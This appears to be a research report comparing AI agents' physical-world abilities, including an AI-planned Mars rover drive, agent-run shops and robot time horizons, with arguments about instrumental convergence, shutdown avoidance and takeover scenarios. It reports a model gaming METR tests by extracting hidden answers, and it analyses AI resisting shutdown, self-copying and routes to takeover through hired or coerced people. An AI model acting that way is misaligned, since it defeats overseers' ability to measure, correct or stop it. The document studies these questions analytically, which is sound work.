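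For drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had Claude plan the route for its Perseverance rover. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* states that the model worked from the same images and data as human planners. The process had five steps:

1. JPL gave the model years of background data from the mission.
2. The model looked for hazards in orbital images and elevation data, and built up a route in ten-metre pieces, according to ARY News' *NASA uses Anthropic's Claude AI to navigate Perseverance rover on Mars* (2026).
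3. It wrote the waypoints in the rover's command language. (One summary credits the engineers with this conversion.)
4. Engineers ran the plan through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They made minor edits before sending it, as Particle.news' *NASA Confirms Perseverance's First AI-Planned Drives on Mars* reports.
5. On Mars, the rover's own navigation software chose the exact path.

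The rover covered 210 metres on the first drive and 246 on the second. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* rounds the planned path to about 400 metres.

The language model planned the route in advance and couldn't change it once the rover was moving. The rover's own software dealt with whatever the orbital images had missed. Each drive took place within a single Martian day, so the drives show little about persistence. They show that a language model can produce a route good enough for experts to use, with small changes, on a vehicle they can't repair.

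Small changes can still be decisive, because one misplaced waypoint could strand the rover. JPL could find out how much the edits mattered by running the unedited plans in its simulator.

### Who decided what

| Project | The system's decisions | People's decisions and work | How often people stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop | Products, suppliers, prices, replies to customers | Restocking and deliveries | Checked every purchase in the second phase; several rescues |
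| Andon Market | Brand, stock, prices, hiring, shifts | Lease, help with permits, work in the shop, final say on dismissal | Several times over employment law, and once over lateness |
| Stockholm café | Permit applications, hiring, orders | Making and serving coffee and food | No count; staff repeatedly made up for bad orders |
| Protein laboratory | Mixtures, analysis, design of the next round | Goal, choice of protein, loading of materials | "Minimal", without a count |
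| Perseverance | Waypoints | Simulation, edits, sending the commands | Reviewed the plan before sending it and made minor edits |

The last column includes different kinds of help. Checking a rover plan in advance prevents a failure, while reminding an agent of its attendance policy comes after months of lateness. When people approve everything beforehand, a project can appear to go smoothly even if many of the system's proposals were bad. The share of proposals that people changed or rejected would be a better measure of the system's own ability, and operators could calculate it from records they already keep.

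In *On Running a Real Business*, the agent at Andon Market wrote that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults "the Board" when it gets stuck. But one of the clerks told IEEE Spectrum, in an interview quoted by Slashdot, "It's almost like I'm running the store". Both could be right, because the agent may well make most of the recorded decisions while the clerk makes the many small ones that nobody writes down.

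### What people add as the hands

These projects test three abilities that the household tests did not, with mixed results. The first is persistence. Agents kept shops open for months, far longer than any robot has worked on a single connected task, but they often failed to apply what they had already decided. A short running summary like MEM's helped a robot through fifteen minutes of cooking, but a shop's five months of policies, prices and promises won't fit into a few sentences, so the system needs a way to select the relevant ones when they are needed.

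The robot tests involve almost no budgeting, and their main limit is time. In the projects lasting days or weeks, AI systems mostly budgeted poorly, except in the later months of the office shop. They revised plans best in the laboratory, where the results were numerical and came back in batches. In the shops, they often revised a plan only after a person complained, and the changes sometimes didn't last.

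People handled all the objects for the language models, and they were unusually forgiving of the models' mistakes. When Andon Café's agent missed the bakery's deadline, the staff bought pastries at a supermarket. At Andon Market, the agent repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster in photographs of the floor and asked a clerk to remove it. The clerk could see that the request made no sense. He also sometimes ignored instructions to check something in the back, because doing so would have left the shop unattended.

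In effect, the people acted as a low-level policy, and they understood the larger goal, noticed errors and recovered from them without being told. Current robot policies do far less of this. A robot that followed the instruction about the coaster would have tried to pull an electrical cover out of the floor. An agent that can barely manage a shop through people would therefore probably do much worse through robots.

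An AI agent can affect the physical world without dexterous robots if it can pay people to do the work. Andon Labs' agents hired staff and ordered goods using only a phone, email and a bank card. But a company employed the staff, guaranteed their wages, monitored the messages and overruled bad decisions, so these projects can't show how long such an arrangement would last without the company.

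## How do physical time horizons compare with those in software?

Andon Market's agent has run a shop for months, but many of its individual jobs, such as reordering stock, would take a person a few minutes. Running time is therefore a poor measure of how hard a task a system can do, so a time horizon uses the time a skilled person would need. METR's safest recent figure for software is at least 16 hours. A rough conversion of the BEHAVIOR results gives about four or five minutes for the best household policies.

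### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts by timing people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of the method, describes about four timed attempts per task by software engineers. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

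P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average β on its software tasks at roughly 0.6. With that value, the formula predicts 35% success on tasks twice as long as the horizon and 80% on tasks about a fifth as long. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), also found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

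A 16-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and agents are typically several times faster on the software tasks that they complete. METR also doesn't count repetition towards a task's length. It treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same rule, Figure's days of package sorting were a three-second task done many times.

### The latest software figures

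In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because only five of its 228 tasks are that long. The human completion times are also less reliable for long tasks. When METR (2026) released the current set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that even the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

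Newer models have made measurement even harder. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks more often than any other public model tested with the same tools, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's time horizon ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating. METR doesn't consider any of these values reliable.

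*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found models weaker at judgement than at coding. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The May figure of at least 16 hours is therefore best read as a minimum for tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

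Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than such benchmarks suggest. If so, the 16-hour figure is a weaker measure of useful work. The gap would matter less for a comparison with BEHAVIOR, which, like those benchmarks, has precise goals and automatic scoring.

### METR's comparison across domains

In July 2025 METR estimated time horizons for other kinds of task from existing benchmarks, without running new experiments. Two of its sources involve the physical world.

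| Domain | Source of human times | Source of success rates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, maths and science questions | Timed attempts, annotations or estimates | METR's own tests and published scores | 50 to more than 200 minutes, doubling every 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Recorded human performances | Public leaderboards | 40–100 times shorter, growing at a similar rate |
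| Self-driving (Tesla FSD) | Distance, at assumed speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways | Drivers' surveys and tracking apps | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Robot manipulation (RLBench) | Length of the demonstrations for 18 tasks | Public leaderboard | No horizon in METR's written results |

For self-driving, METR counted an hour without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task. It assumed a constant failure rate, which makes the 50% horizon equal to the average time between interventions multiplied by ln 2 (about 0.69). A car that averages 60 minutes between interventions would have a horizon of about 42 minutes.

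The Tesla data are weak, since drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work. METR thinks that Waymo, which doesn't publish the necessary figures, is probably far ahead of Tesla. An hour of driving is also partly a long series of similar short decisions, so this horizon reflects how long the system can drive without failing more than how well it can plan.

The RLBench comparison is even weaker, because a simulated arm's demonstration shows how long the arm took, and a person might do the same job by hand much faster. METR lists RLBench among the benchmarks for which it still wants success rates on individual tasks, to check whether longer tasks are harder.

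Results on computer use may be especially relevant to robots, because the two can fail in similar ways. In the OSWorld benchmark, more than 75% of a sample of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, although the agents had often planned the steps correctly. Similarly, a robot can choose the right object and miss the grasp. Yet AI systems improved at computer use about as fast as they did at software tasks, while remaining roughly two years behind.

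### Converting the BEHAVIOR results

No physical horizon that includes the 2026 robots seems to have appeared, but METR's method for benchmarks with only an overall score offers a rough substitute. It assumes that β is 0.6 and finds the horizon that would produce the observed score. The demonstrations for the 2026 BEHAVIOR tasks average 351.5 seconds. If every task had that length, the results would convert as follows:

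| Policy | Full-task success | Approximate 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Second place (IF1001) | 41.2% | 3.9 minutes |
| First place (The North Star) | 48.2% | 5.4 minutes |

Sixteen hours is roughly 180 to 250 times as long. The exact value of β doesn't matter much here, because both success rates are close to 50%. Halving or doubling it moves the second-placed system's horizon only to 2.6 or 4.8 minutes.

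This is still not a true time horizon, and two differences make the robots look better than a strict comparison would. The demonstrations come from people steering a simulated robot remotely, which is slower than doing the chores by hand. If working by hand were three times as fast, the two horizons would shrink to about 1.3 and 1.8 minutes. The policies had also trained on 200 demonstrations of each task, whereas METR wants to know what an agent can do with a task it hasn't practised.

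Other differences put the robots at a disadvantage. BEHAVIOR stops each attempt at one and a half times the average demonstration length, and Astra's results on RoboDojo improved greatly when it was allowed more steps. Some BEHAVIOR tasks also include a step that is hard even for the human operators. METR's times, too, come only from successful human attempts, without correcting for failures, so a task that most people fail can still look short.

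Clock time also understates how many steps a household chore takes. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Dataset* divides an average demonstration into 27 skills, such as opening a door or placing an object, which is about one every 13 seconds. A six-minute chore can therefore require more successful steps than a much longer programming task in which the agent writes most of the code at once.

### Does length predict failure?

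A time horizon is useful only if longer tasks are generally harder. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28% (β below 0.25).

Comparing the two halves of the 2026 competition provides a crude check. IF1001 completed 38.1% of attempts at the 50 older tasks, which average 397 seconds, and 43.8% at the 50 new ones, which average 306 seconds. These figures imply a β of about 0.63, close to METR's value for software. But success rates vary so much within each half that the 5.7-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true β could easily be zero.

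A task's length is a poor predictor of how often a system will complete it, as cooking bacon and packing the refrigerator showed. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* divides the gift-basket task into 15 stages, which by its formula means the average demonstration lasts more than seven minutes. IF1001 completed that task in 2 of 30 attempts, not many fewer than for the much shorter bacon task.

After winning the 2025 competition, Robot Learning Collective similarly concluded that duration wasn't a fundamental obstacle, although longer tasks have more steps to get wrong. The tasks it never completed usually included one very precise movement or a sequence slightly beyond the model's ability.

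On this evidence, task length probably matters on average, but "about four minutes" is not a reliable guide to whether a robot can do a particular four-minute chore. A better test would fit METR's curve to all 100 tasks. BEHAVIOR publishes the demonstrations and IF1001 publishes its success rate on each task, so someone could run this test without a robot.

### Why the gap might last

Software has far more training data than robotics. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) gives the example of Codex, an early OpenAI coding model trained on code from 54 million public repositories. BEHAVIOR's 1,950 hours of demonstrations are a large collection for robotics but cover only 100 chores.

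Software is also easier to check. The same paper cites a "verifier's rule" that the easier it is to verify a solution, the easier it is to train AI to produce one. A program can test software automatically after every attempt, but a robot needs sensors or a person to judge the result, and usually someone to reset the room.

Repeated trials can take much longer on a robot than in software. METR estimates that the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its evaluations could in theory finish in about a day. One robot doing six-minute chores would need 100 hours for the same number of attempts, not counting resets, repairs or time for hot motors to cool. A laboratory can buy more robots, but each one will also wear out.

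Contact with objects remains difficult even in short tasks. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, describe a Physical Intelligence robot that can unlock a door with a key, but it takes about five times as long as a person and hasn't been shown to work on other locks. They say robots are generally 3 to 10 times slower than people. Their main concern is whether skills transfer to new objects and places, which most demonstrations don't test. They consider speed less of a barrier, since a household robot could work while its owner is out.

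Speed matters much more when the world won't wait. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) tested agents on tasks that they had to complete within a limited time. An agent using GPT-6.1 Sol scored zero when its computing time counted in full. When the researchers counted only a tenth of that time, it scored 23.3%, and with a hundredth it scored 46.1%. Human operators scored 85.4% without any such allowance. Faster computing would clearly help, but even a hundredfold reduction left the agent well behind people. (A score of zero can include attempts that started well and ran out of time.)

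### Why it might close

Language-model agents can bring knowledge from text and code to a robot that has little data. This approach has quickly become competitive, with Astra scoring 37% on BEHAVIOR, although Astra also studied recordings of the tasks. Videos of people are another large source, and pretraining on them raised Figure's success rate on three chores from 8% to 56%. Systems can also practise in simulation without breaking anything, as Astra did for the smoke detectors.

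General pretraining also seems to help robots that later specialise. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison with 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts. On nearly all tasks, a pretrained model adapted to the task matched or beat a model trained only for that task.

The recent rate of improvement is perhaps the strongest argument that the gap could close. On the 50 tasks used in both BEHAVIOR competitions, the 2025 winner's public score of 11.2% converts to a horizon of 36 seconds, and IF1001's 38.1% converts to 227 seconds. The horizon therefore grew sixfold in about a year, doubling every four and a half months. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* puts the doubling time for software since 2023 at about four months.

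This estimate is much less certain than the four-minute horizon. If β were 1.2 instead of 0.6, the doubling time would be nine months. The teams also had a second year to improve on the same tasks, so part of the rise may reflect better preparation for this competition.

### What the trends would imply

An optimistic forecast in METR's 2025 comparison suggests that even in domains where AI could then replace people for only seconds or minutes, horizons may grow towards days or weeks by mid-2030. Musk's November 2026 estimate of 12 to 18 months for Optimus is harder to compare with these horizons because it includes neither a task length nor a success rate.

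Naam argues in a November 2026 article that forecasts based on METR's trend already overestimate what AI can do in real research work, and that the error is growing. METR acknowledges that it has too few domains with short horizons to know whether these domains will catch up or stagnate.

The table below calculates dates by starting from the second-placed system's 3.9 minutes in November 2026 and applying three doubling times. Nobody has shown that any of these rates will continue.

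| Assumed doubling time | Reaches one hour | Reaches 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months (BEHAVIOR, 2025–2026) | Spring 2028 | Late 2029 |
| 7 months (software, 2019–2025) | Early 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| 20 months (Tesla self-driving) | Mid-2033 | Early 2040 |

Reaching the days to weeks that METR forecasts by mid-2030 would require nearly the fastest rate. The BEHAVIOR trend is more relevant to household robots than the Tesla trend, but it covers only one year in a simulator, on chores that the teams knew in advance. A slower rate seems more likely for unfamiliar chores in real homes, where robots would also have to solve the transfer problem that Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck.

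## What do goal-directed scenarios assume about planning?

Many scenarios about advanced AI depend on which subgoals a system would choose if someone gave it a broad goal and left it to work. A time horizon doesn't measure this. In a typical scenario, a system with a harmless goal resists shutdown or gathers resources because both would help it succeed. The argument for expecting this was made before there were any robots or language models that could test it.

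### The same steps help with many goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracted them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of the paper, gives the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it would try to stop people from switching it off. More computers would help it play, so it would try to break into other machines and copy itself.

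Omohundro also gives a reason to expect systems to come to pursue goals consistently. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It would travel in circles, using energy without becoming better off by its own standards. A system that could modify itself would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate goals improve the chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. By contrast, an agent will routinely drop or replace ordinary subgoals as it learns more.

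Bostrom attaches several conditions to the thesis. Survival is useful only if the goal extends into the future and the agent could still help achieve it. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that cannot easily obtain and use them, or that faces equally powerful rivals.

Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" mainly discusses a hypothetical superintelligence, for which many of these limits would disappear. Even a goal as small as making 32 paperclips might not limit its use of resources. After making them, it could keep using spare resources to check the count if it had no better use for them.

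Scientific American gives a physical version of the argument. A robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee would have an incentive to disable its off switch, because it can't deliver coffee if someone turns it off.

One objection is that a program can't pursue its goal by means it can't consider. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space that people defined for it. Protecting a power cable isn't a chess move, so the program would never consider it, however much computing power it had. This argument holds for ordinary chess programs but is weaker for a general-purpose language model, which can reason about chess, power cables and the people who might unplug them.

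### Planning and strategic awareness

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turns this difference into explicit conditions. His argument concerns systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
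- **Strategic awareness:** the model it plans with represents reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the environment.

A strategically aware system can predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It must also use these predictions when it plans.

| System | Agentic planning? | Strategic awareness? |
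|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No |
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | Yes | No, because its model covers only the board |
| Self-driving car | Yes for some, in Carlsmith's view | Probably not |
| Language model that writes a business plan on request | Not on that evidence alone | Only if it uses such knowledge in its own planning |

The language model in the last row might write an excellent plan only because such a plan is a likely continuation of the request. It would count as a planner only if it chose its output because of what the output would achieve.

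Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence covers systems that plan with strategic awareness towards faulty objectives. He expects that such a system will, by default, seek power in unintended ways in at least some situations. He presents this as an empirical claim that could be false. For example, an AI that manages an electrical grid might wrongly send electricity only to town A during storms, yet never consider taking over more computers to do it better. Training might produce systems that skip such plans, though Carlsmith suspects this would be hard in a system that can recognize how useful they are.

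He also answers the objection that most people aren't especially hungry for power. Most people won't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. How much power an agent seeks therefore depends on both its goals and how easily it could get that power. A robot that struggles with doors has less reason to attempt an escape than one that could escape easily.

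### A robot with three possible endings

A small example shows how mathematicians have tried to make the argument precise. A person is about to switch off a household robot in a hallway. If the robot allows this, it stays off forever, but if it moves away, it can finish by delivering coffee or folding laundry. Its reward depends only on which of these three endings it reaches, and the rewards are 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

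| Off | Coffee | Laundry | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Allow shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Allow shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Avoid shutdown |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Avoid shutdown |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Avoid shutdown |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Avoid shutdown |

Avoiding shutdown is best in four of the six arrangements, whichever three different numbers are used. If the robot could reach 99 endings by staying on, avoiding shutdown would be best in 99% of the arrangements. No arrangement includes a special desire to survive. Avoiding shutdown is best in most of them because staying on leaves more endings within reach.

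*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves general results of this kind for Markov decision processes, in which an agent observes the current state and chooses an action, and fixed probabilities determine the next state. Suppose one option leads to a set of long-run outcomes that contains a copy of the set behind another option. Under certain conditions on the environment's structure, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as the smaller. It follows that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown in many environments with a permanent off state.

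They also define a state's power as the average reward an optimal agent could obtain from it across many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the highest total reward obtainable from there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. The off state then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A robot that has moved away and can choose between coffee and laundry has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. "Power" in this sense includes having a choice between two chores, which is very different from having control over people.

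### What the theorems leave open

The results count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but designers don't choose rewards at random. If they reliably gave "off when asked" the highest reward, the robot would be in the top two rows of the table. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but warn that it may be hard to specify rewards that avoid harmful power-seeking. Their theorems also cover only optimal agents in finite environments that they can fully observe. A real robot can't see inside a closed refrigerator, and its choices are rarely optimal.

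In addition, rewards change a network during training but don't ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations, as Turner and Tadepalli (2022) point out in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. A robot rewarded for delivering coffee might have learned to follow a familiar route to the kitchen.

Turner and Tadepalli extend the results to agents that don't choose optimally. Their theorem requires the decision-making process to be "retargetable", meaning that changing its settings can redirect it towards other outcomes. In the hallway example, the robot can be redirected in two ways, by swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for coffee or with the reward for laundry. At least twice as many arrangements of rewards therefore lead it to stay on as to shut down. A robot that always accepted shutdown, whatever its rewards, would not be retargetable, so the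 theorem would not apply to it.

Whether a system can be retargeted depends partly on its skill at long tasks. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an older learning method called DQN couldn't learn to leave the first room, so changing its reward couldn't direct it to treasure elsewhere. Go-Explore, a method that explores better, probably could be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable. They think the learning agents of 2022 posed little danger of resisting shutdown because they couldn't learn the long sequences of actions required.

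The shutdown result also depends on whether a system chooses among outcomes or only among immediate actions. Suppose a player will die unless it moves down, and four other moves are available. If it chooses its first move only by the reward for that move, then under most ways of assigning the rewards, one of the other four is best and the player dies. A robot policy that mainly copies movements from demonstrations may be closer to this case than to a planner that compares outcomes. If so, the shutdown result would not apply to it.

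In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a rational agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires, and choosing options that give it more choices later. He doesn't find a general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases he does find support Bostrom's forecast of catastrophe weakly at best.

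David Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often combine: that resources are useful for many goals, that agents will pursue them, and that agents will do so to the point of disempowering humanity. In his 2024 paper, *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, he argues that the leading theorems fall well short of supporting the third claim, which is much stronger than the other two. For example, the hallway robot has a reason to step away from the switch, but that doesn't give it a reason to seize the building.

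The count also depends on how we divide up the endings. If the robot could be switched off either in the kitchen or at its charging dock, and the rewards treated these as different, there would be two endings on each side and the majority for staying on would disappear. Defenders of the theorems could fairly reply that a real robot can reach far more endings if it stays on than if it is switched off.

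The theorems therefore strengthen one part of the argument, the claim that a capable planner with an arbitrary goal often has a reason to keep its options open. They don't give the probability that a trained system has such a goal, notices the reason and acts on it.

### Does finishing a long task require wanting something?

In a 2023 essay, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that AI's weakness at long-horizon tasks and its lack of behaviour that resembles wanting are more or less the same fact. In his sense, which makes no claim about feelings, a system wants an outcome if it keeps finding new ways to steer towards it when obstacles arise.

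The coffee robot shows why this is plausible. In an unfamiliar office, it might find that the lift is broken, the coffee machine has no water and someone has moved the cups. A robot with a fixed list of movements would fail at the first of these problems, so one that reliably returned with coffee would have to take the stairs, find water and look for the cups. An observer could predict that robot's behaviour better from its goal than from any list of steps.

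Soares's claim doesn't settle whether the robot would treat a person at the off switch as another obstacle. Two robots could overcome broken lifts and missing cups equally well but respond differently when a person tells them to stop. One might stop because its goal is to fetch coffee for as long as someone wants it to, while the other finds a way round the person. They would succeed equally often whenever nobody interfered, so tests of long-horizon skill alone couldn't distinguish them. Soares doesn't assume that a system will want what its developers intended, and its ordinary performance might not show whether it does.

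In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler argues that very capable AI could instead take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some services could produce long and sophisticated plans while others criticised or carried them out, and none would need a lasting goal of its own.

For a coffee delivery, one service could propose three routes, another could check them for hazards, and a person could choose one. The robot would then have twenty minutes to make one delivery. Once the coffee arrived, the task would be complete whether the robot was on or off, which removes most of the reason to resist shutdown from then on.

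Shutdown during the twenty minutes would still prevent success, so limits on time and resources make resisting shutdown less useful but don't eliminate the incentive. The arrangement also becomes harder to maintain as tasks grow longer and less predictable. A robot that must ask for a new plan whenever it finds a broken lift will be slow, but letting it replan alone makes the delivery service more like the persistent agent that Soares describes.

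Carlsmith replies to Drexler partly by defining his terms so that agentic planning can last for a single episode and a system can be an agent even if its parts aren't. The separate parts of HoloMind, the household agent tested in LongAct, all work towards the same goal. Dividing a system into modules therefore doesn't by itself produce Drexler's bounded services. The limits on what each service can do, and for how long, matter more.

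Carlsmith accepts that an automated economy might rely mainly on systems without agentic planning, since specialised factory machines may not need it and fear of accidents could discourage its use. But he thinks planning is useful for so many tasks that companies will have strong reasons to build it in. Drexler shows that long-range planning can exist without lasting goals, while Soares gives a reason why the most self-sufficient systems may not be built without them.

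### How plans reach the physical world

A system with a dangerous plan needs a way to carry it out. Carlsmith considers automated infrastructure, including factories, laboratories, vehicles and weapons, which a system might control by hacking. He also considers human labour, which it might obtain through payment (as Andon Labs' agents did, with a company's backing), promises, persuasion or threats.

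These routes have their own limits. An AI that hires people must get money and may have to hide its purpose. New chip factories cost billions of dollars, and large construction projects are hard to conceal. Carlsmith stresses that seeking power is different from getting it. Even so, his estimate of the probability that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 rose from about 5% in 2021 to more than 10% in 2022.

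Other scenarios rely on a rapid build-up of industry. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, AI systems first automate AI research and become superintelligent. Governments then let them direct the construction of robot factories in special economic zones. In one of its two endings, the AI kills humanity with biological weapons after the robot economy has become large enough to run without people.

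Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, examine the physical side in *The Industrial Explosion*, also from 2025. They expect three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. They estimate that this infrastructure could reproduce itself about once a year.
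3. Very small machines build structures at the scale of molecules and could eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

If the number of robots doubled every year, 100,000 robots would become about 100 million in ten years. The first stage needs few skilled robots, but the second needs robots that can do nearly all the work. If robots did 95% of the labour in every product and people still had to do the other 5%, output could rise at most twentyfold with the same number of human workers. If robots did 99%, the limit would be a hundredfold. The last few jobs that need people, such as unusual repairs, could therefore determine how much output grows.

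| Route | Who or what handles the objects | Does it need skilled, general-purpose robots? |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling robots in ordinary places | Robots | Yes |
| Taking over automated equipment | Machines built for particular jobs | No, but the equipment limits what the system can do |
| Paying, persuading or threatening people | People | No |
| Directing a human workforce in industry | People, with existing machines | No |
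| Expanding factories without people | Robots and specialised machines | Yes, at least for construction, repair and unusual faults |

A robot's failure to load a washing machine is therefore strong evidence against some routes in the near term but almost irrelevant to others. It is also weaker evidence about factories than about homes, because designers can arrange a factory around its machines. An AI that works through people instead of robots still faces the planning problem, because it has to coordinate those people, keep track of earlier decisions and respond when they refuse.

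### Six assumptions that can be tested

The scenarios combine several abilities that researchers can examine separately. The coffee example suggests a test for each.

| Assumption | A test | What would be weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system forms subgoals from a broad goal | Ask it to keep an office supplied with coffee for a month, without supplying the steps | It follows a list that a person or the training data provided |
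| It completes long dependent sequences | Measure full-task success when an early mistake can ruin later steps | It repeats one short task thousands of times |
| It persists over days | Interrupt it, then check whether it still acts on earlier decisions and promises | It merely stays switched on |
| It replans in unfamiliar settings | Use a new building with a broken machine and no practice runs | It handles familiar objects in new positions |
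| It adopts useful subgoals that nobody requested | Provide a chance to gain access or prevent an interruption, without suggesting it | It causes an accident or copies a habit from its demonstrations |
| It can act at scale | Count the people, robots or sites it can direct, and how often people must rescue it | It succeeds in one supervised demonstration |

Different scenarios need different combinations of these assumptions. An AI that works through hired people could meet the second assumption by coordinating a long project, even if it couldn't control a robot arm. A takeover against the operators' wishes normally requires subgoals that nobody requested, but a person using a capable system to do harm could supply the harmful subgoals directly.

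## Do systems that act in the physical world adopt subgoals nobody gave them?

In staged tests, robots controlled by language models have sometimes behaved as if they had a goal of their own, such as staying switched on. Few of the tests rule out simpler explanations. Such behaviour is easy to over-interpret, so it helps to decide before testing what would count as evidence of such a goal.

### A test for an unrequested subgoal

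A step counts as an unrequested subgoal if it meets three conditions:

- The instruction neither states nor implies it, and it doesn't come from the demonstrations or from the rest of a language model's prompt.
- It guides several actions.
- The system drops or changes it when it stops helping with the larger goal.

Suppose someone asks a robot to carry a large box to a storeroom. Chairs in the corridor leave just enough room to pass, but the robot moves them against the wall before picking up the box. If the chairs had blocked the corridor completely, the instruction would have implied moving them, just as cooking the hot dogs implied opening the refrigerator. Because the robot could have squeezed past, moving the chairs is unrequested as long as no prompt or recording includes it.

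Moving the chairs takes several actions. To test whether the robot moves them only when doing so is useful, researchers could replace the box with an envelope. If the robot then leaves the chairs alone, it was probably moving them because of the box. If it still moves them, it may just have a habit of tidying.

This subgoal is harmless and perhaps welcome, so passing the test doesn't show whether a system is dangerous. It would be less welcome if someone had placed the chairs to keep people off a wet floor. The chairs could also end up against the wall for other reasons.

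| Explanation | What happened in the corridor | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The robot mistook a chair for the box | Compare its object labels with the camera images |
| Side effect | It brushed the chairs aside as it drove past | See whether it left its route to reach them |
| Ambiguous instruction | The person said "get the corridor ready for the box" | Reword the instruction and repeat |
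| Copied habit | Operators moved chairs in the recordings | Search the recordings |
| Imitated story | The prompt resembled fiction about a robot with a mind of its own | Describe the same situation in neutral terms |

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to the envelope check on a language model that navigated small mazes written as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent picked up the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and only one contained a useless key, it collected the key 67.3% of the time.

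The prompt explained what the key did, so collecting it was a derived subgoal. But the result shows why a robot experiment needs a comparison in which the step is useless. Someone who saw only one of the runs without a door might have thought the agent had a plan for the key.

### Why the two main designs differ

A policy trained on demonstrations has little ability to represent a goal that is absent from those demonstrations. For example, one 2026 BEHAVIOR entry has task codes only for that year's 100 chores, and none for staying switched on.

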